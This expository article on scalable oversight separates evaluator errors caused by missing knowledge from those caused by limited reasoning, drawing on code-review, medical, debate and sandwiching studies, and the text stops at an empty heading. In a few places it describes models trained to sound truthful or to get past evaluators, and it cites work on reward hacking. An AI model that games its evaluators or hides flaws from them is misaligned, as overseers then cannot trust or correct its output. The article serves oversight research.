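# Missing Knowledge and Limited Reasoning as Causes of Evaluator Error

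## What are the two ways an evaluator can fall short?

An evaluator is the person or model that decides whether an AI system's output is correct or good. Developers need evaluators while they train a system and again once people use it. In a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a language model's answers, a second model learns to imitate their scores, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Developers can also replace the human raters with an AI model. After training, somebody still has to decide whether to act on a given answer or accept a given piece of code, and the number of these decisions is growing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI already writes 75% or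 more of their new code.

A wrong verdict in training affects more than the answer being judged, because the model learns from it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

Scalable oversight is the field that works on this problem. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe its aim as supervision that stays reliable even after AI systems have knowledge or abilities that their supervisors lack. A 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term earlier for the problem of making good use of limited human supervision. Most of the work is still experimental, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using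 one of the field's protocols in production.

### A missing fact and a lost thread

Suppose a hospital patient who takes valproate to prevent epileptic seizures develops an infection that resists the usual antibiotics. A doctor asks an AI system for a treatment plan. The system recommends meropenem, a strong antibiotic from the carbapenem family, and continuing the valproate at its normal dose. The plan reads well, names a suitable antibiotic, and takes the patient's allergies into account.

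It is also dangerous, because carbapenems lower the level of valproate in the blood. Petrucelli, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Clinical Sequelae of the Carbapenem-Valproate Interaction*, reviewed records from two Boston hospitals and found that valproate levels fell by a median of 62% among patients taking it for seizures. Seizures followed in 62 of 134 hospital stays, though the study had no comparison group, so some of those patients might have had seizures anyway. According to *Analysis of Drug Interaction Between Valproic acid and Carbapenems*, doctors at one South Korean hospital prescribed both drugs to 183 patients over six years and consulted specialists about the interaction in 35% of the cases.

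An evaluator has a **knowledge gap** when she lacks a fact or piece of expertise that would correct her verdict if someone supplied it in usable form. For example, an evaluator who has never heard of the interaction between valproate and the antibiotic can reread the plan for an hour and still approve it, but a single sentence from a pharmacist would change her mind. A paper on how valproate moves out of red blood cells would do little for a lay evaluator, even though it bears on the interaction. She needs to hear that the antibiotic can cut the drug's level by more than half.

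An evaluator has a **reasoning gap** when she has the facts she needs but cannot carry the inference through with the time, memory and skill available to her. For example, she may be checking a mathematical derivation of fifty steps, each of which a good secondary-school pupil could do. Step 6 sets *x* equal to *y*. Step 31 divides both sides by *x* − *y*, which is zero, so the conclusion is false. She knows that dividing by zero is not allowed, but she approves the derivation because by step 31 she has forgotten step 6.

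Other fields make similar distinctions. In psychology, according to the course handout *Resource Allocation Theory*, Norman and Bobrow in 1975 distinguished tasks in which poor data limit performance from tasks in which mental resources do. In political theory, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that ordinary accounts of information asymmetry treat it as a problem of disclosure, in which the overseer could understand the agent's actions if the agent shared what it knew. Computer scientists formally distinguish missing information from limited computation.

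Reasoning gaps also vary in depth. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) contrasts a judge's 200-page opinion, which a diligent reader can eventually follow, though it may be difficult, with a superintelligent system whose reasoning no human could follow, even with full access to it. The fifty-step derivation is like the legal opinion, because an evaluator with a week to work through it carefully would find the problem at step 31.

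### Why a long chain defeats a careful evaluator

The derivation would be hard to check even if no step depended on an earlier one. Suppose the evaluator judges any single step correctly with probability *p*, and suppose her errors are independent of each other. The probability that she judges all *n* steps correctly is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. For an evaluator who is right about 98% of individual steps, which is careful work, the figure for fifty steps is

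0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

She gets through the whole derivation without a mistake about one time in three. Her chances are even at 34 steps and 13% at a hundred. To have a 90% chance over fifty steps, she would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time, which means one error in roughly five hundred steps.

How much this hurts the verdict depends on which mistakes she makes. If she sometimes sees errors that are not there, she will find fault with a sound fifty-step derivation 64% of the time. Given the flawed derivation, she will probably catch step 31, but she will also flag about one sound step on average, and must then work out which objection is right. If all her mistakes are oversights, she would seem to miss the one false step only 2% of the time, but her 98% accuracy is an average over easy and hard steps. A false step that remains in a finished derivation is likely to be where checking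 is hardest, and more so if training has rewarded the model that wrote it for getting past evaluators.

The assumption that errors are independent can also fail, in either direction. A tired evaluator makes her mistakes in clusters. If her errors in a second reading were independent of those in the first, and she settled every disagreement between the two correctly, she would get only 0.04% of steps wrong, and the chance of a flawless check would rise from 36% to 98%. But people who misread a line once tend to misread it again, so a second reading by the same person helps much less than that.

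### How to tell which gap caused an error

Both evaluators in the examples approved a wrong answer. The approval doesn't reveal the cause, and asking the evaluator afterwards is less informative than one might hope. Medicine has long dealt with this problem. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* describes 88 students who misdiagnosed 304 of 704 cases, and sorts the mistakes into faulty knowledge and faulty processing of information. Some were easy to sort. For example, one student noted acid-resistant rods in a blood culture but missed tuberculosis because they could not remember which pathogen the rods indicate.

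Practising doctors' errors are harder to sort into these two kinds. A well-known review of 100 diagnostic errors attributed only about 3% of them to missing knowledge and the great majority to flawed reasoning. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) give reason to doubt that split in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*. They showed 62 hospital residents some cases of one disease and then new cases that looked similar but had a different cause. The new cases were easy to misdiagnose because the recently seen disease comes to mind first. Residents who knew the distinguishing signs of the diseases well mistook the new cases for that disease 0.35 times out of four on average, compared with 0.97 for residents who knew them less well. The two groups spent the same time on these cases, about 79 seconds each. So an error that a reviewer would class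 as flawed reasoning depended heavily on knowledge. The study measured the residents' knowledge and did not change it, so there could be other explanations, but Mamede and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment of their own in which teaching doctors more about the diseases made them less prone to this error.

That earlier experiment suggests a better method, which is to change what the evaluator has and see whether the verdict changes. In the full test, evaluators judge the same AI outputs with the relevant facts, with step-by-step help, with both, or with neither, and the experimenter compares their accuracy. Step-by-step help might be a worksheet that splits the judgement into small questions, or a tool that keeps track of earlier results.

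In this example with invented numbers, half of the outputs are wrong, so guessing yields 50% accuracy. The accuracies are as follows.

| Task (invented numbers) | Neither | Facts only | Step-by-step help only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan with one obscure drug interaction | 55% | 90% | 56% | 91% |
| Fifty-step elementary derivation | 55% | 57% | 86% | 87% |
| Dosing plan for a patient on six drugs | 55% | 58% | 57% | 88% |
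| Problem that turns on one formula | 55% | 86% | 84% | 88% |

The drug interaction is a knowledge gap and the derivation a reasoning gap. In each, one kind of help does nearly all the work.

Judging the dosing plan requires both knowledge and reasoning. The evaluator must know how each drug affects the others and work through the doses in the right order, since each adjustment changes the next. Giving her only the facts raises accuracy by 3 points, and giving her only help with the reasoning raises it by 2. Giving her both raises accuracy to 88%, compared with the 60% expected if the two gains added up. An experimenter who tested each remedy separately, with 100 verdicts in each condition, could not tell gains that small from chance and would conclude that neither remedy had any effect.

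An evaluator who lacks the formula can look it up or derive it with guidance, so either kind of help is enough. Cases like this make the distinction less clear than the two opening examples suggest, because much of what experts know consists of conclusions they once needed many steps to reach and now reach in one.

The test works only if the fact sheet gives the evaluator only facts and the worksheet only helps her reason. If the fact sheet states that the plan is unsafe, she doesn't have to work that out herself. A worksheet that asks whether the patient takes valproate reveals the fact she was missing. Evaluators should also get fact sheets with correct outputs, or they will know that something is wrong whenever they receive one.

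Few published studies run all four conditions, but some run part of the test. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) tested whether language models reason badly because they are unsure of the right answer. It gave models the correct answer, then measured how well they found faulty steps and how sound their own reasoning was. There was no consistent improvement, and the paper concluded that uncertainty about the answer was not the cause. That seems right, but the final answer is only one of the facts a checker might lack, and knowing that a derivation's final answer is wrong does not show which rule the derivation broke.

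### What the distinction leaves out

Some evaluators fail even though they have the facts and could follow the argument. The clearest case is an evaluator who does not look at the output. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts, and they quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Evaluators who do not look at the output would not read fact sheets or worksheets either.

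Bias is another cause of evaluator error. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known technologies. Before reading any arguments, the judges in their debate experiment chose correctly 41.3% of the time. Somebody who lacked the facts would guess and score about 50%. Part of the reason the judges did worse is that about half of them, by design, began with a false belief about the wider topic, which made the false statement look likelier. Information may correct a false belief, just as it may supply a missing fact, but the evaluator has to give up the belief to accept the information, and she may refuse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) concerns a related problem, evaluators' beliefs about the AI system itself. A person who already trusts the system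 may defer to it on answers that she would have questioned from a stranger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reliable oversight in the presence of systematic human error as an open research problem.

Evaluators can also disagree because their values differ, which is neither missing knowledge nor limited reasoning. Two evaluators can agree on every fact about a dying patient and still disagree about whether an AI system should have advised her to stop treatment. In other cases, nobody knows the relevant fact. For example, neither the evaluator nor any expert she could ask knows whether a new drug does harm after twenty years of use, so the fact sheet can't include the answer.

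### Remedies and the gaps they fit

Researchers study remedies mostly with an experimental design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Non-experts supervise a model that is more capable than they are but less capable than experts, and the experts check the result at the end. Bowman and colleagues, who ran an early version, describe the non-experts as lacking "some crucial skills or knowledge", which covers both gaps.

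The usual remedies for a knowledge gap are experts, search, and cited evidence, meaning quotations or links that let the evaluator check a claim against a source. A reasoning gap is usually addressed with adversarial argument or with decomposition, which splits a judgement into smaller questions that the evaluator can answer. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) treats two well-known proposals, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, as forms of decomposition, because both break a hard evaluation into parts that people can supervise. A related training method scores each intermediate step of an answer. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics and coding, and open-ended work often has no step that anyone can label right or wrong.

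The main form of adversarial argument is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides. Researchers hope that each debater will expose the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. This depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. In the standard version, the experimenter assigns the answer, which is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the AI picks the answer. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with a knowledgeable but untrustworthy adviser and a judge who cannot check its claims.

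Experimenters have tried debate on both gaps, so it does not fit one as neatly as the other remedies do. Michael and colleagues created a knowledge gap by letting debaters quote from a story that the judge could not read. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) created something closer to a reasoning gap in a model judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and keeping its replies under fifty words. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debates on both kinds of task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Most judges did better with a debate than on their own when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. The results were mixed when judge and debaters had the same information and differed only in ability.

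## Which of the two makes people miss errors in code and long answers?

Developers who want fewer wrong verdicts need to know whether missing knowledge or limited reasoning causes most of them, because a fact sheet does little for an evaluator who has lost track of an argument. Much of the evidence comes from code review, in which programmers check a colleague's changes to a program for errors before the team adopts them. Both gaps cause misses there, but many reviewers also overlook errors they would have recognised if they had been looking for them.

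### Sorting one missed error

The four-condition test shows which kind of help raises accuracy across many evaluators. To learn why one evaluator missed a particular error, an experimenter can help her in stages after she approves the flawed output. The experimenter first points to the faulty place without saying what is wrong. If the evaluator now recognises the error, her attention or her search failed. If she doesn't, the experimenter supplies a fact, such as how one drug affects another. If that is enough, she had a knowledge gap. If not, the experimenter walks her through the steps, and if she then sees the error, she had a reasoning gap.

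Half of the evaluators should get the walk-through first and the fact second. If everyone got the fact first, a problem that depends on one formula would always count as a knowledge gap, even though an evaluator could either look up the formula or derive it. Researchers also couldn't distinguish evaluators who needed only the walk-through from those who needed both kinds of help.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a bug in code that ChatGPT wrote. A user asks for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a directory called /safedir. The function checks that the file's full path begins with "/safedir", so it accepts files in a different directory called /safedir-old. It also accepts a symbolic link inside /safedir that redirects to a file outside it.

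Suppose a reviewer approves this function. If she notices the problem with /safedir-old as soon as somebody points at the line, she had read it too fast. Another reviewer may have to work through a case. The path /safedir-old/passwords begins with "/safedir", so it passes the check, but the file is not in /safedir. He had a reasoning gap, because he found the problem without being told anything new. A reviewer who has never heard of symbolic links has a knowledge gap, and she won't see the problem they cause however long she looks at the line, but one sentence about them would be enough for her to see it.

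*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) includes a flawed answer to a question about a story. The narrator describes a quiet king who gives no orders and does every job himself, and ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The answer, a summary of the setting, places the story in a medieval kingdom but should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. Evaluators could miss this for any of three reasons. One may have skimmed the last line, and will see the mistake when somebody points it out. Another may never have heard of Minecraft. A third may know the game and have read the line, but take the name for a joke until somebody asks how it fits with a king who does all his own work.

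The rule is harder to apply when an error involves two places. In the fifty-step derivation, the division at step 31 is wrong only because of step 6. An experimenter who points at both steps has done most of the reasoning for the evaluator. It is fairest to point only at step 31 and count any mention of step 6 as help with the reasoning. Experimenters should also point at some correct lines, or evaluators will learn that every line pointed out contains an error.

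### Telling reviewers that a flaw exists

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment closest to the first stage of this rule. The researchers asked 146 people, most of them working software developers, to review about 140 lines of new code for managing employees' holidays. The code had a security flaw, and the researchers did not mention security beforehand.

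Each reviewer saw one of two versions of the flaw. Both arise when a program accepts user input without checking it, and the same principle fixes both. In the first, the program pasted the user's text straight into a database command, so an attacker could type in a command of their own. Programmers call this SQL injection, and it appears in textbooks and even in a well-known web comic. In the second, the program accepted a number without checking its limits, so a user could gain something by entering a negative one. No standard example teaches programmers to recognise this second version.

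After the review, Braz and colleagues told the reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what type it was or where, and invited anyone who had missed it to look again.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

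Eighty reviewers missed the flaw at first, and 20 of them found it after being warned that there was something to find. The warning did not explain how either attack works, so about a quarter of the misses were failures of attention or search. Pointing to the line itself would probably have helped more reviewers find the flaw. A few of the 20 had noticed it the first time but had not felt sure enough to report it. Most of the others said they had been checking for something else. One wrote that "in the second review I was actively looking for security flaws".

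A second planted error supports that explanation. The code also contained a bug unrelated to security, which 76 reviewers found in the first review. Nobody found it in the second, although many of the reviewers who looked again had missed it the first time. The warning seems to have led them to search for security problems, and people searching for one kind of error tend to miss other kinds.

The 60 reviewers who never found the flaw are harder to explain. Some of those who missed the SQL injection did not know that the pattern was dangerous, which is a knowledge gap. Missing the unchecked number looks more like a reasoning gap, because every programmer knows that numbers can be negative, but a reviewer has to think of entering one and then follow what the program does with it. However, the reviewers who caught it mostly credited a habit of checking whatever users can type in. Reviewers who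 reviewed code often and thought about security while writing their own were also more likely to find a flaw in the first review. Having taken a security course made no measurable difference once the analysis controlled for such factors.

At the end, Braz and colleagues showed everyone the flaw's location and type and explained how it worked. If they had first shown only the location, they would have learned how many of the 60 needed the explanation.

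### Errors spread over several places

The code that Braz and colleagues used was short, and reviewers could see everything they needed on one page. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, gave reviewers a more demanding task. Fifty people, 46 of them professional developers, reviewed a small change to a text editor, with 31 lines of code, and then two large ones, with 233 and 490 lines. The three changes contained 22 errors. Six were what the researchers call delocalised, meaning that a reviewer could find them only, or much more easily, by combining several parts of the code. In one example, two parts of the code each look fine on their own, but one defines a function that takes a column's old position and then its new one, and the other calls it with the two in the opposite order.

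Forty-five of the reviewers also took a test of working memory, in which they had to remember a series of letters while doing arithmetic between letters. Reviewers with higher scores tended to find more of the delocalised errors. The correlation was 0.24, where 0 means no association and 1 means that the two rankings match perfectly. For errors in a single place it was −0.01. People with low scores rarely found many delocalised errors, but only some people with high scores did. The time a reviewer spent mattered more than working memory.

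We would expect this pattern if reasoning gaps cause some misses. Working memory does little to help a reviewer recall that a boundary check is wrong, but it matters when the reviewer must hold one part of the program in mind while reading another. *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (2021) found that people who work through a program by hand can keep track of about seven variables and their values. When they used a remembered value in mental arithmetic and got it wrong, they had usually recalled the value of a different variable. The evaluator who has lost the value of *x* by step 31 of the derivation is in the same position. Still, 0.24 is a modest correlation in a small sample, and Baum and colleagues could not rule out that an unmeasured trait explains both the memory scores and the errors found.

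Their other comparison is better evidence about knowledge. The small change and the 490-line change both contained a call with two of its arguments swapped, so the researchers could see whether the same person found the same kind of error in both. Of the 25 people whose first large change was the 490-line one, 19 found the swap in the small change, and only nine of those 19 also found a particular swap in the large one. Nobody found that swap in the large change after missing the one in the small change. The ten who found only the swap in the small change knew that swapped arguments are an error and how to spot one, so missing knowledge cannot explain why they missed the other.

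The cause of these misses is less clear. The large change may have overloaded reviewers' memory, or they may have put in less effort than the task needed. Baum and colleagues reasoned that if overload was the cause, reviewers with low memory scores should have had the largest drop in performance from the small change to the large ones, but they found no reliable sign of that. Reviewers were also getting tired or bored, since they spent an average of 30 minutes on the first large change and 21 on the second. *First Come First Served* (2022) raises the same two possibilities for reviewers who read a change file by file. Their attention may flag before they reach the last files, or the earlier files may have used up their working memory. Either would make the last files the worst reviewed.

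The two experiments cannot settle which gap is more common, because each kept one gap small. Baum and colleagues chose changes that needed little special knowledge, and years of experience with Java, the language of the code, had almost no association with the errors found. Braz and colleagues chose a short change that anyone could follow, so probably few reviewers lost track of it. In both experiments, volunteers reviewed unfamiliar code, and the researchers had planted most of the errors. Code written by AI systems may contain different ones.

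### What people miss in AI outputs

Two experiments from the time of the first widely used language models measured what evaluators overlook in text and code by testing how much a model could add to what they found. In both, a model read an answer and wrote critiques, short comments that each name a flaw.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* reports an experiment in which people criticised summaries of passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that another person had planted and tried to hide. Evaluators working alone found that flaw 27% of the time, while those who also saw eight model-written critiques found it 45% of the time without spending appreciably longer. Assisted evaluators were not much more likely to make invalid criticisms. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of their critiques to be valid, compared with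 73% of those from unassisted evaluators.

Missing knowledge probably explains few of the unaided misses, because evaluators could check the summaries against the passage and had no time limit. But the instructions told them to read only as much of the passage as they needed, and an evaluator who hadn't read the relevant paragraph couldn't notice that a summary misreported it. A critique also supplies every kind of help at once. A comment that the summary should mention the video game gives the location, the fact and the conclusion, so we can't tell from the gain from 27% to 45% which of these the evaluators had needed. Even with critiques, evaluators missed more than half of the planted flaws, either because no critique mentioned them or because the evaluator passed over the one that did.

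McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI did a similar experiment with code in 2024. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and asked other contractors to review the programs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each program. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, but they still caught far fewer of the bugs than GPT-4-based models. However, the models also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a model did this less often than the model alone.

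McAleese and colleagues then read the contractors' reviews to see why the contractors had done worse. The reasons they give, in order of importance, are that the contractors wrote fewer comments, that they sometimes lacked knowledge of the field or of a particular Python library, and that some of the bugs were hard to find. This is the closest any of these studies comes to sorting evaluators' misses on AI outputs by cause, but it is an informal judgement without counts.

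The ranking also does not match the two gaps neatly. A reviewer may write few comments because she stopped looking too early or because she failed to see the bugs for some other reason. "Hard to find" could describe a bug that takes many steps to trace or one that only a specialist would recognise. The second reason is the clearest, and it is a little surprising, since the contractors had manuals to consult. A reviewer probably looks up a function only if she already suspects it. Similarly, the evaluator who has never heard of the interaction between valproate and the antibiotic would have no reason to open a manual.

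### Right verdict, wrong error

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew where the errors were and could check whether an evaluator found them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write in *FindTheFlaws* that most research on scalable oversight checks only the verdict. An evaluator who rejects a flawed derivation because she objects to a sound step is then marked correct, although she missed the error. To catch such cases, Recchia and colleagues assembled five datasets of long solutions, some correct and some flawed, and had experts mark or describe the errors in most of the flawed ones. The datasets cover medicine, science, mathematics, Python programming, and a specialist group of law, surgery and the invented language Lojban.

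They then asked evaluators to decide whether a solution is correct and, if it is not, to name the error. An AI model judged whether the named error matched the experts' description. The next table shows how human experts did on both tasks and how the best AI model did at naming errors. The verdict score is an F1 score, which is high only if the evaluator accepts most of the correct solutions and few of the flawed ones. A perfect score is 1.

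| Material | Experts' verdicts (F1) | Experts named the error | Best model named the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical questions | 0.55 | 34% | 80% |
| Law, sentence by sentence | 0.91 | 59% | 82% |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 0.94 | 85% | 82% |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about Python solutions | 0.89 | 60% | 77% |
| Python arguments with a right verdict but a wrong reason | not measured | 26% | 40% |

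The first row comes from a single clinician. Since 62 of the 222 answers were correct, an evaluator who accepted every answer would have scored 0.44, and the clinician did only a little better. Several clinicians together produced the reference verdicts, and one doctor does not know everything that several do. That points to a knowledge gap, but one doctor may also read less carefully than several. The three clinicians who did much better on surgery voted on each sentence separately. This forces an evaluator to look at every sentence, which removes much of the searching, but the questions were also different and there were three clinicians instead of one.

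The legal and Python experts were good at noticing that something was wrong but much worse at saying what it was. Some of that gap may come from disagreement about how to describe an error, since the human experts' scores were lowest where the errors were subtle. In the last row, where arguments reached the right verdict for a bad reason, both experts and models usually failed to find the fault. A person who agrees with the conclusion has less reason to search the argument, so many of these misses may also be failures of attention.

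Recchia and colleagues also ran something close to a test of missing information on a model. On graduate-level science questions, the best model, OpenAI's o3, named the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. When it was also shown the correct solution, it named the first error in 79%. So o3 could find some errors with the correct solution that it missed without it. However, the margins of error overlap, and the correct solution supplies both facts and reasoning, so this result cannot separate the two gaps either. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. The marked errors are still useful for applying the coding rule, because an experimenter must know where an error is to point it out.

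### Why sorting errors afterwards is unreliable

Medical researchers have been sorting mistakes by cause for longer than AI researchers have, and they still disagree. The review of 100 diagnostic errors attributed them mainly to faulty synthesis, meaning the doctor had the information but combined it badly. The most common form was premature closure, in which the doctor settles on a diagnosis that seems to fit and stops considering others. Geoffrey Norman and colleagues argued in 2017 that missing knowledge is the more important cause, and that training doctors to watch for their own biases had done little good.

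Both sides can disagree about the same case because premature closure describes what a doctor did without explaining why. A doctor may stop at a common disease because she forgot to consider a rare one or because she has never heard of it. The patient's notes will look the same either way, since they record the diagnosis she made and not the ones she could have made. A reviewer who reads the notes later also knows the right answer, which makes the clues look obvious and the mistake look like careless thinking. Mamede and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the doctors' knowledge directly.

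Asking reviewers why they missed an error does not settle which cause was responsible, because the result depends on how researchers classify the answers. Braz and colleagues asked the reviewers who never found the unchecked number why they had missed it. The answers mentioned a lack of attention ten times, a focus on other parts of the code nine times, mistaking the ordinary bug for the security flaw eight times, and a lack of knowledge or experience six times. Lack of knowledge comes last on this count, but Braz and colleagues point out that a reviewer who mistakes an ordinary bug for a security flaw may not know what a security flaw looks like. If those eight answers are counted as lack of knowledge, it rises to 14 mentions and comes first.

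Helping the evaluator in stages is more reliable, because the experimenter sees what she can do with each kind of help and doesn't have to rely on her account of what was missing. But this method has its own bias, because pointing at a line also means she no longer has to keep the other 489 lines in mind. If somebody had pointed at the swapped arguments in the large change, the ten reviewers who missed them would probably have recognised the error at once, and under the rule these would have counted as ten failures of attention. But if they missed the error because the rest of the code had filled their memory, those were reasoning gaps. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter would have to place the same error in outputs of different lengths and give some evaluators a tool that keeps track of earlier parts for them.

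## What do experiments with non-expert evaluators show?

Most of the code reviewers described so far worked alone. An evaluator can also question the AI system whose output she is judging, for example by asking for a fact she lacks or having it go through an argument step by step. But a system that was wrong the first time may be wrong again when she asks. Sandwiching experiments test whether non-experts who question a model reach better answers than they or the model would reach alone.

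### Keeping the experts out until the end

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021 with models in mind that seemed to have more knowledge than their answers showed. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on far more medical writing than any doctor could read, but also on rumours and outdated advice, so it might answer a question about a symptom as a stranger on an internet forum would. Cotra asked how people who know little medicine could get the best advice the model could give, and how they could tell that they had got it. She suggested similar experiments in other fields, such as having people who speak only English, with nothing but a dictionary, try to train a model to translate French as well as it would if bilingual people had trained it.

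The experts take no part until the end. In Bowman and colleagues' version, the non-experts may not ask the experts anything or use material the experts have written, because the experiment is practice for a time when nobody knows enough to correct the model. The non-experts must judge for themselves when the model is doing the task well.

This rule limits what sandwiching can show about knowledge gaps, because the non-experts can get a missing fact only from the model. If they succeed, they have learned true facts from an unreliable source, which is harder than looking them up in a textbook.

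### Exam questions and five-minute stories

Bowman and colleagues ran the first test of the idea in 2022, in a simplified form. Participants could talk to a model but not train it, and the researchers used questions with known answers, so they did not need experts to check the results.

The experiment had two arms. In one, participants answered questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. These mainly create a knowledge gap, since a question may depend on what lawyers mean by a "negative covenant". The other arm used QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, which other researchers have also used to test debate. Any educated English speaker can answer the questions after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes with the full text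 on screen. This is closer to a reasoning gap, though not purely one, because participants also lacked the facts in any paragraph they hadn't reached.

Five people worked on each arm. Each answered 100 questions with the model's help and then another 100 without it. The researchers excluded one person from each arm's results for doing far better than the others without help. One answered 84% of the exam questions correctly, compared with an average of 57% for the other four. The other scored 89% on the stories, compared with 49%. The next table shows the remaining people's accuracy. Every question had four options, so guessing would yield 25%.

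| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed stories (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best method, the model wrote its reasoning 20 times, and the researchers used the attempt that a scoring model rated highest. In both arms, a person using the model scored about ten points higher than this. But the experiment was small. Even if the four people were typical, the margin of error on their assisted accuracy would be between four and nine points, depending on how often they got the same questions wrong.

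Leaving out the two high scorers also makes the results harder to interpret. Bowman and colleagues could not rule out cheating, but they thought that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. They excluded both because each had beaten the model without help and so could not represent an overseer who knows less than the system. With them included, average unassisted accuracy would have been about 63% on the exam questions and 57% on the stories, still below the model's best. However, a model is least likely to help people who do well alone, so the published averages probably make its help look more reliable than it was.

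Unlike real overseers, the participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. This doesn't seem to have helped much, since assisted accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first half of the questions and the second.

### How participants questioned the model

Participants learned to trust the model's facts on the exam questions and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option separately, as a true-or-false question, and cleared the model's memory in between so that it would not repeat an earlier mistake to stay consistent. One question concerned a deed that restricted how a buyer could divide up farmland. The participant asked the model to define three of the four possible answers, one at a time, and then asked which of them applied to a limit on lot size. A layperson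 who has the definitions can choose the right answer in a single step, so the participant was missing knowledge that the model could supply.

For the stories, participants commonly asked the model to quote the passage that contained the answer, then searched the text for the quotation. If the model paraphrased instead, its reply usually contained a distinctive term, such as "radium gun", that they could search for.

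Bowman and colleagues measured the gap between people's stated confidence and how often they were right. With the model's help, this gap fell from 17 points to 7 on the stories but doubled from 6 to 12 on the exam questions. The difference may be because participants could check claims by searching the stories, while those who asked about property law had nothing to search. The researchers saw some of the latter accept plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the four people's combined vote reached the maximum possible confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct.

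### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

The participants' careful questioning may not have raised their scores on the exam questions. *Confirmation bias*, a paper led by Gabriel Recchia, includes a new analysis of their conversations with the model. Participants sent an average of 4.52 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.60 when they ended up with the wrong one. Accuracy was highest when they sent no messages. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the difference was larger, at 3.61 messages against 5.80. On the stories, participants sent the same number of messages whether they were right or wrong.

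Participants could have produced the pattern on the exam questions by answering themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy would have worked less well on the stories, because participants did not have time to read enough to know the answers.

This strategy can beat both the person and the model although nobody assesses an argument. Suppose an evaluator knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions. The model is right on a share *a* of the questions she knows and a share *b* of the questions she doesn't know. Alone, the model scores

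*ka* + (1 − *k*)*b*.

If she answers the questions she knows and accepts the model's answers to the others, she scores

*k* + (1 − *k*)*b*.

Her lead over the model is the difference, which is *k*(1 − *a*).

People who score 57.2% on questions with four options are doing about as well as somebody who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest. If the model was right 57.2% of the time both on the questions that person knows and on the ones they don't, they would score 75.6% by using the model's answers only for the ones they don't know. The people with the model scored 75.4%. The close match is probably luck, since the model may well have done worse on the questions that people found hard. But the calculation shows that people could gain this much without any skill at judging the model.

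The evaluator's lead over the model depends on how often the model is wrong on questions whose answers she knows. When the model is right on 57% of those questions, her lead is 18 points, and when it is right on 95%, her lead is about 2. Once the model knows everything she knows, *a* is 1 and her accuracy is the same as the model's. She never corrects a mistake on a question whose answer she doesn't know, and developers need scalable oversight to catch those mistakes.

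The evidence that people used this strategy is indirect. Hard questions lead to longer conversations and also to more wrong answers, so errors would be more common in longer conversations even if each extra message helped a little. An experimenter could test this by assigning conversation lengths at random.

### When evaluators know almost nothing

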